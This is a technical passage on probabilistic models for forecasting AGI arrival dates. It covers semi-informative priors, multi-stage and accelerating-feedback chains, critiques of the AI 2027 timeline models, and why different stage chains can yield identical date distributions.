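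His summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, describes four comparison groups. He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and thinks their chance of success in the first 50 years should be at least 5%. He uses developments that transformed work and society to set an upper limit on the chance, because they are much rarer, with perhaps two examples in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He gives little weight to other technologies that scientists are now working towards, and the least to notable mathematical conjectures.

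He chooses a starting chance of 1 in 300 per year and considers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. With one virtual success, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is then 16/379, or 4.2%.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for a trial, because the effort in each year has grown so much. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, the central estimate rises to 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%. After averaging over such rules and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, Davidson estimates a probability of 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

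Averaging over the rules also lowers the hazard over time, because failure counts most against the rules that expected early success. If a forecaster gives equal weight to starting chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the weight on the first drops from a third to 7% by 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, but would be 9.5% if she wrongly kept the weights fixed. High starting chances also have the odd effect of making failure strong evidence that AGI can't be built at all. If the probability that it can't be built starts at 20%, it rises to 67% by 2020 when the alternative is a yearly chance that began at 1 in 10, but to only 23% when that chance began at 1 in 300.

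In this framework, decades of failure count against confidence that AGI will come soon, but they don't show that it is very unlikely to. Davidson finds that failure since 1956 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but can't justify a figure below about 5%. To reach a lower figure on this evidence, someone must have expected before research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. This seems right given the formula, but it also means that the answer depends mostly on the probability assumed at the start, which rests on loose analogies.

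The framework deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, which is the evidence that changed the AI Futures dates. Davidson concedes that its near-term probabilities are too high for this reason. Adding only the fact that AGI didn't arrive by 2025 lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years are left.

### If AGI takes several steps

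One objection to assuming a constant chance of AGI per year is that nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, because too many things had to come first. Davidson responds by splitting AGI into several independent goals, each with its own beta distribution. AGI arrives when all the goals have been met.

He adjusts the starting chances so that the probability of AGI in the first 100 years stays the same, since his figure of 1 in 300 already allowed for AGI needing several things. This makes AGI less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. For calendar-year trials, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100.

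The same effect is stronger in simulations with steps that must happen in order. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI starts lower than in the one-step model but becomes higher after about 50 years. By then, the models' yearly chances are within a factor of two of each other. The hazards for one and two stages with an unknown rate also converged.

In his appendix, he also replies that someone who thinks success was impossible in the first ten years can set the model's start date to 1966. He admits this is crude, because the chance of success should rise gradually rather than jump. He also argues that the overall spread of dates matters more than whether research consists of independent trials, and that other reasonable distributions with the same inputs would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two.

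All of this depends on not knowing how many steps are left. The only news in the model is that AGI isn't finished, so for all the forecaster knows one step remains. Information that several remain makes a huge difference, as a second calculation by Davidson shows. Here every unfinished goal had a 50% chance in its first year and has then failed for 64 years:

| Goals still unfinished in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
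|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Each extra goal multiplies the chance for 2036 by 20%. Even if researchers had already met 997 out of 1,000 goals, the chance for the last three would still be 0.8%, because the model assumes that success with one goal doesn't change the chance of success with the others. Davidson uses this case to show how strong the independence assumption is. In practice, anyone who saw 997 hard problems solved would expect the last three to go fairly quickly.

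### Stages that share a cause

Independence matters just as much when the mean length of every stage is known. In the example with stages of 2, 3 and 5 years, a single factor, such as available funding, might set the pace of all three. The stages could then last 2E, 3E and 5E years, where E is a single random number drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each stage on its own has the same distribution as before, but the total is now 10E, a single exponential wait with a mean of 10 years.

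The chance of arrival within three years rises from 7% to 26%, and the chance of waiting more than 20 years rises from 7% to 14%. Slow stages and quick ones no longer cancel out, so the standard deviation rises from 6.2 to 10 years. With a weaker link, where the correlation between each pair of stages is 0.5, the standard deviation is 8.3 years.

The link also lets a forecaster learn about later stages from earlier ones. If the first stage takes four years instead of two, E must be 2, and the other stages will take 16 years. If the stages were independent, she would still expect the others to take eight. Real links are weaker, because each stage's length depends on its own chance events as well as on shared money and chips.

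### Multiplying probabilities by a deadline

Some forecasters skip the distribution of dates. They choose a deadline, estimate the probability of each necessary step by then and multiply. This is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already succeeded by the deadline. The three-stage example, with a deadline of three years, shows what happens otherwise:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Product |
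|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stages, each given the one before | 78% | 44% | 21% | 7% |
| Fully linked stages, each given the one before | 78% | 58% | 57% | 26% |
| Independent stages, each judged from today | 78% | 34% | 7% | 2% |

The last row is a mistake. Seen from today, stage three has a 7% chance of being over in three years. That figure already includes the need to finish stages one and two, so multiplying it by their probabilities counts the same obstacles twice. The second row is valid but harder to estimate. If the stages are linked and stage one ends in time, research is probably moving fast, so the probabilities for the later stages should be much higher than they look from today.

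Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the method to AI. They wrote for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is already in use at scale. They list ten steps:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
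|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
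| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product of the ten figures is 0.4%, even though none of them is absurdly low and their geometric mean is 58%. The geometric mean would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 92% for the product to reach 45%.

Critics of such arguments call the method the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. They point out that people who divide an event into many steps rarely give any step a probability close to one, and forget how much the success of earlier steps should raise the later probabilities. Multiplying ten such probabilities makes almost any event look unlikely. People also tend to overlook ways of reaching the goal that skip a step.

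Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low, and they name two possible errors: ignoring parallel routes and using probabilities that aren't fully conditional. They say they made neither. Their steps don't assume a particular algorithm, although they do assume that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips. They would have given substantially lower probabilities for cheap chips and for the growth of chip factories and power plants if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps succeed. The same assumption makes them less optimistic about regulation and war, because they expect governments to react to a world in which AGI is close.

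This is a fair answer to the charge that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ignored the links, but it is harder to tell whether they adjusted enough. The amount of computation AGI needs affects at least two steps. It is one of the main uncertainties behind their 16% for running costs, where they allow for needs four orders of magnitude above or below their estimate for the human brain. It also affects chip production, which they consider easy if AGI needs about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needs a billion. If running costs do fall below $25 an hour, AGI probably has modest computing needs, so their 46% for chip production may be too low in that case.

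A more specific objection is that the 62% chance of derailment from the last five steps is too high. The first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, and if they do happen, it will probably be just before the deadline, which leaves little time for derailment afterwards. Sanders replied that derailment means a war or a new law that comes before AGI and delays it, not an event that undoes it later.

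That makes the order of events sensible, but a chip industry that has grown enormously by 2043 has already avoided being derailed by a war. Multiplying the figures is therefore valid only if the first five were estimated for a world without wars, new laws or other disruptions, which isn't how the table describes them. Even so, dropping all five derailment steps raises the total only from 0.4% to 1.1%, which is too little to close the gap with the judges.

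A probability for a single deadline also doesn't show how fast the probability grows afterwards. The paper gives 41% by 2100, and Sanders later guessed 3% by 2053, without much thought. These figures imply an average hazard of about 0.0002 per year from 2023 to 2043, 0.003 over the next decade and 0.01 for the rest of the century. The hazard rises, as it does in a long chain, whereas under a calendar-year rule of the kind Davidson uses it falls from the beginning.

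### The gaps behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* rested partly on a model that added up uncertain stage lengths instead of multiplying probabilities. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch published the model in April 2025 in the scenario's *Timelines Forecast*, and the AI Futures Project has since replaced it. The milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

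This "benchmarks and gaps" model starts with the date on which AI systems reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between doing well on those tasks and doing the real job. Lifland's estimates, in months at the pace of progress of the time, were as follows:

| Gap | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people much longer | 18 | 2–144 |
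| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 0.8–45 |
| Several interacting projects at once | 1.4 | 0.5–4 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI development | 1.7 | 0.5–6 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1–48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1–30 |

For most of the gaps, the top of the range is at least 30 times the bottom. The simulation drew the gaps with a positive correlation, so a simulated history with one long gap tended to have others. If the gaps were perfectly linked, each percentile of the total would be the sum of that percentile for each gap. With Lifland's figures, the total would then have a median of about 43 months, with a 10% chance of less than 6.3 months and a 10% chance of more than 24 years.

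If the seven gaps were independent, and each was lognormal with the stated range, the chance of a total below 6.3 months would be under 2%, because every gap would have to be shorter than that. The median total would be longer than 43 months, because one gap alone has about an even chance of exceeding that, and the other six add to it. The correlation therefore makes very early dates more likely and the median earlier, without changing the estimate for any single gap.

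Nobody can measure this correlation, because there is no set of past superhuman coders whose gaps could be compared. One reason to think it is positive is that the same researchers, chips and money go into closing every gap. But effort can also move from gaps that are closing easily to ones that aren't, which would weaken the correlation. Adding the times for each gap assumes that the gaps close one after another. If companies work on several at once, each estimate should include only the extra time that its gap requires after the earlier ones have closed.

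## When progress speeds up the later stages

In the chains so far, a forecaster might learn something about the next stage from the end of the previous one, but finishing one stage never changed how fast the next one went. AI research may work differently, because a better model writes more of the code and runs more of the experiments for the next model, which then arrives sooner. The *feedback assumption* is that each advance raises the rate of the next one, so that later stages are shorter on average than earlier ones.

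Progress can also slow the later stages, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which effect would be stronger if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. By 2017, for example, image recognition needed an eighteenth of the computing power it had needed in 2012 for the same results. If software improves faster than research effort grows, progress should accelerate once AI systems do the research.

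Eth and Davidson find that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. They measure effort by the number of human researchers, a rough proxy. Experiments need computing power and training a new system can take months, but they think more efficient experiments and training runs could plausibly get around both bottlenecks.

When progress speeds up later research, much of the progress comes near the end of the period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In the model, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the start. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, and AI takes about 15 of those months to cover the first half of the capability index.

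### An endless chain with a finite length

Li and colleagues calculate the probabilities for a chain of this kind in an October 2026 preprint. In their model, each advance multiplies AI capability by the same factor, and the waiting time for each advance is exponentially distributed. The rate of the next advance is proportional to capability raised to the power ε ("epsilon"), which measures the strength of the feedback after allowing for diminishing returns. For illustration, they set ε to 0.39 by subtracting 1.01 (how quickly ideas get harder to find) from 1.40 (the returns to research effort). Both estimates come from a working paper by Chan and others.

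Suppose each advance doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. Each doubling multiplies the rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each wait averages 0.763 times the one before. The average waits are 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and so on. Even if the series never ends, these averages add up to a finite total of 19 months, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to one.

To get the general formula, measure time in units of the current expected wait and write q for the ratio of each average wait to the one before. The total is

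T = E₀ + qE₁ + q²E₂ + …

where the E's are independent exponential waits with a mean of 1. The mean of the total is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q). The variances add up in the same way to 1/(1 − q²). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

coefficient of variation = √((1 − q)/(1 + q))

With q = 0.763, the mean is 4.2 times the current wait and the coefficient of variation is 0.37, about the same as for an Erlang distribution with seven or eight equal stages. The endless chain is no more predictable than that because its later waits are too short to offset much of the variation in the first few.

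Li and colleagues treat the endpoint, by which infinitely many advances would have occurred, as a feature of an idealised formula rather than a realistic prediction. There is no such endpoint if the rate of advances levels off at some capability, or if each advance starts to help research only after a fixed delay for training and deployment. In a version with a three-month delay and no randomness, capability eventually squares about every 6.4 months but never becomes infinite.

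A real milestone would come after a finite number of advances. In the example, the ninth doubling, which brings the total improvement to 512-fold, arrives after 17.3 months on average. All the later doublings together take less than two months more, so the date depends little on how many of them the milestone requires.

The result also depends on the exponent being above zero. At zero the waits stay the same length on average, and below zero they get longer, so the total time is infinite in both cases. Li and colleagues prove that chance in their model affects when the endpoint occurs but not whether it does.

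It makes a large difference how big a single advance is. The rows below all start with the same average growth in capability and use the same exponent:

| Size of each advance | Mean total, months | Coefficient of variation | 90% range, months | Chance of ending within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 0.04 | 15.5–17.9 | Almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 0.14 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 0.37 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
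| Tenfold | 25.2 | 0.65 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

As with the Erlang distribution, a forecaster can get a more confident answer just by assuming finer steps. Li and colleagues say that the size of an advance doesn't correspond directly to anything in the data, and they warn that their numbers illustrate the theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

### Advances of unequal size

In practice some advances are much bigger than others. Li and colleagues show that, for a given mean, the total varies least when all the advances are equally large. They also find a family of unequal sizes, with mostly modest advances and a few very large ones, for which the total has exactly a gamma distribution. In one member of this family, when ε is 0.39, half of all advances raise capability by less than 81%, and one in ten multiplies it more than sevenfold.

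For that member, the total has exactly an Erlang distribution with four equal stages, each with the same mean as the current wait. We can check this by splitting the total into the first wait and the remainder. The remainder has the same distribution as the total, except that it is shortened by a random factor because the first advance has raised the rate. Multiplying a four-stage Erlang wait by that factor gives a three-stage one, and adding the first wait brings it back to four stages.

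An endless chain in which each advance speeds up the next can therefore give the same probability for every date as a four-stage chain with no feedback.

### Closer to the end, and just as unsure

In the equal-advance model, uncertainty about the date shrinks in months as the end approaches, but not as a proportion of the expected time left. After any number of advances, the rest of the chain is a copy of the original with every wait shortened by the same factor. The mean and standard deviation of the time left therefore shrink by that factor too, and their ratio stays the same.

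In the doubling example, the forecast starts at 19 months with a standard deviation of 7. After five doublings, the expected remaining time is 4.9 months with a standard deviation of 1.8, and after nine it is 1.7 months with a standard deviation of 0.6. The coefficient of variation is 0.37 each time. The forecaster already knows the exponent, the size of the advances and the current rate, so all of this uncertainty comes from randomness in the remaining waits. In a real forecast, learning an unknown rate or exponent could reduce the coefficient of variation, but not below 0.37.

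The forecast also changes awkwardly. Because the waits are memoryless, the expected remaining time stays at 19 months until the first doubling arrives, so the expected date moves a day later for each day without one. When the doubling arrives, the expected remaining time immediately drops to 14.5 months.

Li and colleagues derive a rule from this for when to start a response. For a twelve-month response to have a 95% chance of being ready before the end, it must start while the current expected wait is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected wait is 4.5 months on the first day, so it is already too late to reach 95%, and a response started that day has an 86% chance of being ready.

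### Telling acceleration from steady progress

Someone who saw the waits getting shorter would have a warning, but random waits vary so much that a few short ones prove little. Li and colleagues ask how many advances an observer needs to see. In one world the rate stays constant. In the other, the natural logarithm of the rate rises by ℓ with every advance. The observer knows the starting rate and the value of ℓ, sees every advance from the beginning, and makes a single decision after a number of advances fixed beforehand. For small ℓ, keeping the chance of error at 5% in both worlds takes about

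3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) advances

After k advances, the log-rates in the two worlds differ by kℓ, and the next wait adds evidence roughly in proportion to the square of that difference. Over n waits the evidence adds up to about ℓ²n³/3, so the number of waits needed to reach a fixed amount of evidence scales as ℓ^(−2/3).

For advances of 1%, ℓ is 0.0039 and the observer needs 130 of them. They take 6.6 months on average, and 60% of the initial expected duration remains. For doublings, ℓ is 0.27 and the observer needs nine. The formula gives 7.6 because it is only an approximation for small ℓ. By the time the observer of doublings learns that progress is accelerating, 17.3 months have passed on average and only 8.8% of the initial expected duration, or 1.7 months, remains.

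These are the best possible results for an observer who knows a great deal. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate would need about 60% more advances when ℓ is small. If ℓ is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of advances is enough for every value, because a slight enough acceleration would produce waits almost indistinguishable from steady ones. The observer therefore has to decide first on the smallest acceleration worth detecting.

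Real observers can't even count advances reliably. For example, Li and colleagues describe the 722 mathematical manuscripts, all written by an internal model, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later after someone found a sign error. It isn't clear whether to count these as 722 advances, 719, 372 or far fewer.

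### An uncertain exponent

The exponent ε is an estimate, and the working paper behind the 0.39 allows for values on both sides of zero. When ε is small and positive, the total time is roughly 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate of capability. The total therefore exceeds t only if ε is below 1/(gt). If the forecaster's probability for ε is spread fairly evenly just above zero, the probability of this is proportional to 1/t, so doubling t only halves it.

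With a known exponent, the chance of a long wait falls exponentially, but a 1/t tail falls so slowly that the mean wait is infinite, even though the chain is certain to end for every positive exponent. The hazard after a long wait is about 1/t, like that of a single stage with an unknown rate and *a* = 1 in the previous section, so a forecaster can believe in runaway acceleration and still have a falling hazard.

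Li and colleagues choose a distribution for the exponent that matches a published range of estimates. It gives a 74% chance that the exponent is positive. If it is, the median time to the end is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. They stress that the calculation doesn't validate either the distribution or the range.

### Two curves through one series

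Forecasters of AI milestones mostly use smooth curves instead of random waits, and they represent the feedback assumption as a bend in the curve. The main data come from METR, which estimates a "time horizon" for each AI system. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

The April 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* included a simpler model alongside the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The simpler model extended METR's time-horizon series until it reached the horizon of a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The starting horizon was 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months.

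This is the chain of shrinking waits again, with q = 0.9 and no randomness. The doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total, and then the horizon is infinite. titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the forecast's code, objected to this curve at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

One objection is that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. The starting horizon has no effect, so a system that could manage only a nanosecond of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as a more capable one. According to titotal, a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

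The forecast didn't use the curve all the way to infinity, since it stopped at the horizon required for a superhuman coder. But the approach to infinity also makes that requirement matter less. Jurkovic set it at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, these are about 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes:

| Horizon required | Regular doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
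|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

These times leave out the forecast's separate allowance for AI speeding up research. The two forecasters' disagreement about the requirement changes the time by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the other.

The more basic problem is that METR's series couldn't show which curve was right. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to its 11 data points and found a negligible difference in fit. The *AI 2027* type of curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months of work at the same date. Curves that become infinite on a particular day also have a poor record. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster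 and two co-authors fitted such a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data, and it became infinite on 13 November 2026.

The detection formula suggests that if each doubling of the horizon were a single random advance, telling 10% shrinkage from regular doublings would take at least 14 doublings from a known start. Fourteen doublings would take the horizon from 15 minutes to about two years of work. Horizons probably grow through many smaller steps, which would make the shrinkage detectable sooner, but measurement error in each point would make it harder to detect.

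Without enough data, the choice has to rest on arguments about AI. The forecast had offered several:

- The extra skills needed to go from a week-long task to a year-long one may be fewer than those needed to go from an hour to a week. titotal doubts this for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.
- METR had found doublings every 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with every 7 months over 2019–25. That could be a lasting change to a faster exponential, or a one-time gain from a new training method.
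- A superhuman system should in principle manage tasks of any length. But METR scores absolute success, so the horizon stays finite as long as longer tasks are harder, and the forecast itself expressed doubts about this argument.

titotal also found feedback in the curve that the forecast called exponential. The simulation made research faster as AI improved, so even this version accelerated. Run backwards, Jurkovic's version implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. His own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. A graph that the *AI 2027* team had circulated as its prediction turned out not to come from the model at all.

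Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points, including the one about the graph, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They conceded that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible. They kept their position on the main question, arguing that important influences on AI progress have no good data and that leaving them out would be worse than estimating them by judgement. They also said that without any built-in superexponential growth, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall substantially but stay above 10%.

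They have a point about the missing influences. Even an exponential curve assumes that feedback exactly offsets diminishing returns and any slowdown in spending. But titotal's fits show that the data gave almost no reason to prefer one accelerating curve over another, so a reader who trusted the early dates was mostly trusting the forecasters' judgement.

### Changing the model more than the data

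In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model. The new model still extends METR's series to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, but it ties the horizon's growth to computing power and software progress rather than to calendar time. It then simulates how AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, up to a Superhuman AI Researcher and beyond.

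The group said that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, and that improvements to the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. With every input at its median, the older superexponential version had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The group broke the five years down roughly as follows:

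| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input | 1 year later |

Only about 0.6 of a year came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The two-year item is a correction to the feedback. The old model implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, so doubling the speed of research would double the growth of software efficiency forever. It also overestimated how much AI would help along the way, partly because of a bug in the code.

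The new model also has weaker feedback after AI takes over research. The group measures this by the ratio between the time AI takes to double the speed of research and the time the previous doubling took. This ratio was about 0.7 in the old model, and its median is 1.2 in the new one if only research taste improves. At a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take about 3.2 times as long as the first, and at 1.2 they take 26 times as long. The ratio is below one in 38% of the new simulations, so the model doesn't rule out runaway acceleration. More computing power and better coding would also speed up progress.

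The forecast for the years before full automation still depends a lot on whether METR's series grows superexponentially. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one and kept his other settings, the date of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date became 2030.

Newspapers reported the new model as a large retreat from a prediction of doom in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, objected that the reports had compared an old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. A distribution with a long tail of late dates usually has its mode before its median, so part of the reported delay came from the change of statistic. The four-stage Erlang total above has its mode at 3 waits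 and its median at 3.7.

Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Before that, both medians had moved much further in the other direction. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018, on a rough reading of his forecasts at the time, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

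In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was 2030 and Lifland's was mid-2032. By April 2026, both medians had moved roughly two years earlier, undoing much of the delay the new model had introduced. Later that year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace *AI 2027* had described.

That update also made the forecast less dependent on METR's series. The group now estimates the Automated Coder's arrival date in three ways and weights the results. One method extrapolates "coding uplift", or how much faster AI makes software engineers. The group is much less uncertain about the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder than about the corresponding time horizon. This method also depends less on exactly how the curve bends.

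In Kokotajlo's figures from August 2026, the Automated Coder is about 21 months away if the excess over normal speed doubles at regular intervals, and 18 months away if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. When the required time horizon was ten years of work, the same 10% shortening brought the date forward by three years.

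## Why different chains can give the same distribution

An endless chain of accelerating advances can have the same distribution of milestone dates as a chain of four equal stages with no feedback. Mathematicians call a chain, with its starting probabilities and rates, a *representation* of the distribution it produces, and every phase-type distribution has infinitely many representations. However many total times we observe, they cannot show which chain produced them.

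### Two stages in either order

Suppose a milestone needs two independent exponential stages, one with a mean of 2 years and the other with a mean of 5. The sum of two durations doesn't depend on which comes first, so both orders have the same survival function:

P(T > t) = (5/3)e^(−t/5) − (2/3)e^(−t/2)

The order starts to matter when someone sees the first stage end. The expected remaining time is then 5 years if the short stage came first and 2 years if the long one did.

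Two forecasters who disagree about the order of the stages can't settle the matter by waiting for the milestone. After four years without it, the one who thinks the short stage comes first puts the chance that stage two has begun at 79%, while the other puts it at 32%. Both expect to wait another 5.4 years, because 0.79 × 5 + 0.21 × 7 and 0.32 × 2 + 0.68 × 7 are equal apart from rounding. Although they disagree about how far the research has got, they give the same probability that the milestone will arrive by any future date.

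The stages of 2, 3 and 5 years in the example can come in six possible orders. Once the first stage ends, the expected remaining time is 8, 7 or 5 years, depending on which stage came first.

### Stages that leave no trace

The number of stages can be as hard to identify as their order. Suppose each stage takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one year and has a 10% chance of being the last. Stages end at a rate of 1 per year, so the hazard of reaching the milestone is 0.1 per year whichever stage is under way. Because this hazard is constant, the total time has the same distribution as a single exponential stage with a mean of 10 years.

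The run contains ten stages on average, but has a 12% chance of containing more than 20. Because the number of stages varies, the chance of arrival within three years is 26%, compared with 0.1% if there were always exactly ten stages.

Adding a stage to a chain can also leave its distribution unchanged. An exponential wait with rate μ has the same distribution as an exponential stage with any faster rate λ followed, with probability 1 − μ/λ, by a second exponential stage with rate μ. For example, if μ is 0.1 per year and λ is 0.5 per year, a wait averaging ten years becomes a stage averaging two years, with an 80% chance of a second stage averaging ten years. The mean is still 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 years.

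To check the whole distribution, add the survival functions of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

(μ/λ)e^(−λt) + (1 − μ/λ) × [λe^(−μt) − μe^(−λt)]/(λ − μ)

Since 1 − μ/λ equals (λ − μ)/λ, the second part simplifies to e^(−μt) − (μ/λ)e^(−λt). The terms in e^(−λt) cancel and leave e^(−μt), the survival function of the original wait. A modeller can do this to any stage of any chain, any number of times.

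The same replacement can turn two alternative routes into one path. The earlier example had an even chance of a 3-year route and a 17-year route. The 17-year wait is equivalent to a 3-year stage followed, with probability 14/17, by a 17-year stage. Both routes then begin with a 3-year stage, so the forecast is equivalent to a 3-year stage with a 7/17 (41%) chance of a 17-year stage after it.

In the two-route model, the route is fixed from the start but unknown to the forecaster, while in the one-path model, chance decides after the first stage whether a long second stage is necessary. Both models give the same distribution for a single wait, so that distribution can't show whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. After ten years without the milestone, a forecaster using the two-route model is 94% sure that the field was on the slow route all along, and one using the one-path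 model is 88% sure that it is in the long second stage. Both put the hazard at 0.075 per year.

### The general rule

All chains with a given number of stages follow one rule. As before, α is the list of starting probabilities and S the matrix of rates. Choose any matrix B that has an inverse and whose rows each sum to one. Then the pair

αB and B⁻¹SB

has the same survival function as α and S. In the powers of B⁻¹SB, each B meets a B⁻¹ and cancels, so the square is B⁻¹S²B, the cube is B⁻¹S³B and so on. The matrix exponential is a sum of such powers, which makes it B⁻¹exp(St)B. The new survival function is therefore

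αB × B⁻¹exp(St)B × 1 = α exp(St) B1 = α exp(St) 1

The last step works because the rows of B sum to one, so multiplying B by a column of ones gives a column of ones. Rizk, Burke and Walsh also prove the converse in *On the Non-uniqueness of Representations of Coxian Phase-Type Distributions*: if two chains have the same number of stages, the same distribution and no redundancy, then some matrix B of this kind links them.

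For the 2-year and 5-year stages, let the first row of B be (1, 0) and vary the second:

| Second row of B | Mean length of stage one, years | Mean length of stage two, years | Chance that stage two sends the work back to stage one | Expected remaining time when stage one first ends, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 18% | 4.1 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 5 | 2 | 0% | 2 |

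The chain in the middle row has two equal stages and frequent setbacks, and it gives every date the same probability as the other two chains do. Any first entry between 0 and 0.6 also works, so infinitely many two-stage chains between the two orders give this same distribution. Above 0.6, the rate of going back from stage two to stage one becomes negative. The formula still gives the right survival function, but no real process has a negative rate.

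### Eleven unknowns and five numbers

A general chain with two or more stages has more unknowns than its distribution can determine. With n stages, it has n(n − 1) rates between stages, n rates of reaching the milestone and n − 1 free starting probabilities, because the starting probabilities must sum to one. That makes n² + n − 1 unknowns. Its survival function is typically a weighted sum of n exponentials, with n decay rates and n weights that also sum to one, so at most 2n − 1 numbers describe the distribution.

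| Stages | Unknowns in the chain | Numbers in the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 5 | 29 | 9 |
| 10 | 109 | 19 |

For three stages, more data on total times would give more precise estimates of the same five numbers but would not determine the six that are missing. Those six are the free entries of B, which has nine entries and three rows that must each sum to one.

Considering only chains with 2n − 1 unknowns does not always lead to a single answer. Coxian chains, the ones with shortcuts to the milestone, have exactly that many. Rizk, Burke and Walsh simulated 5,000 waits from a three-stage Coxian chain and fitted the same kind of chain to them from ten different starting guesses. The fits converged on two answers with the same likelihood. In one, the stages averaged 1.75, 5.82 and 10.98 units of time. In the other, the first two averages were swapped.

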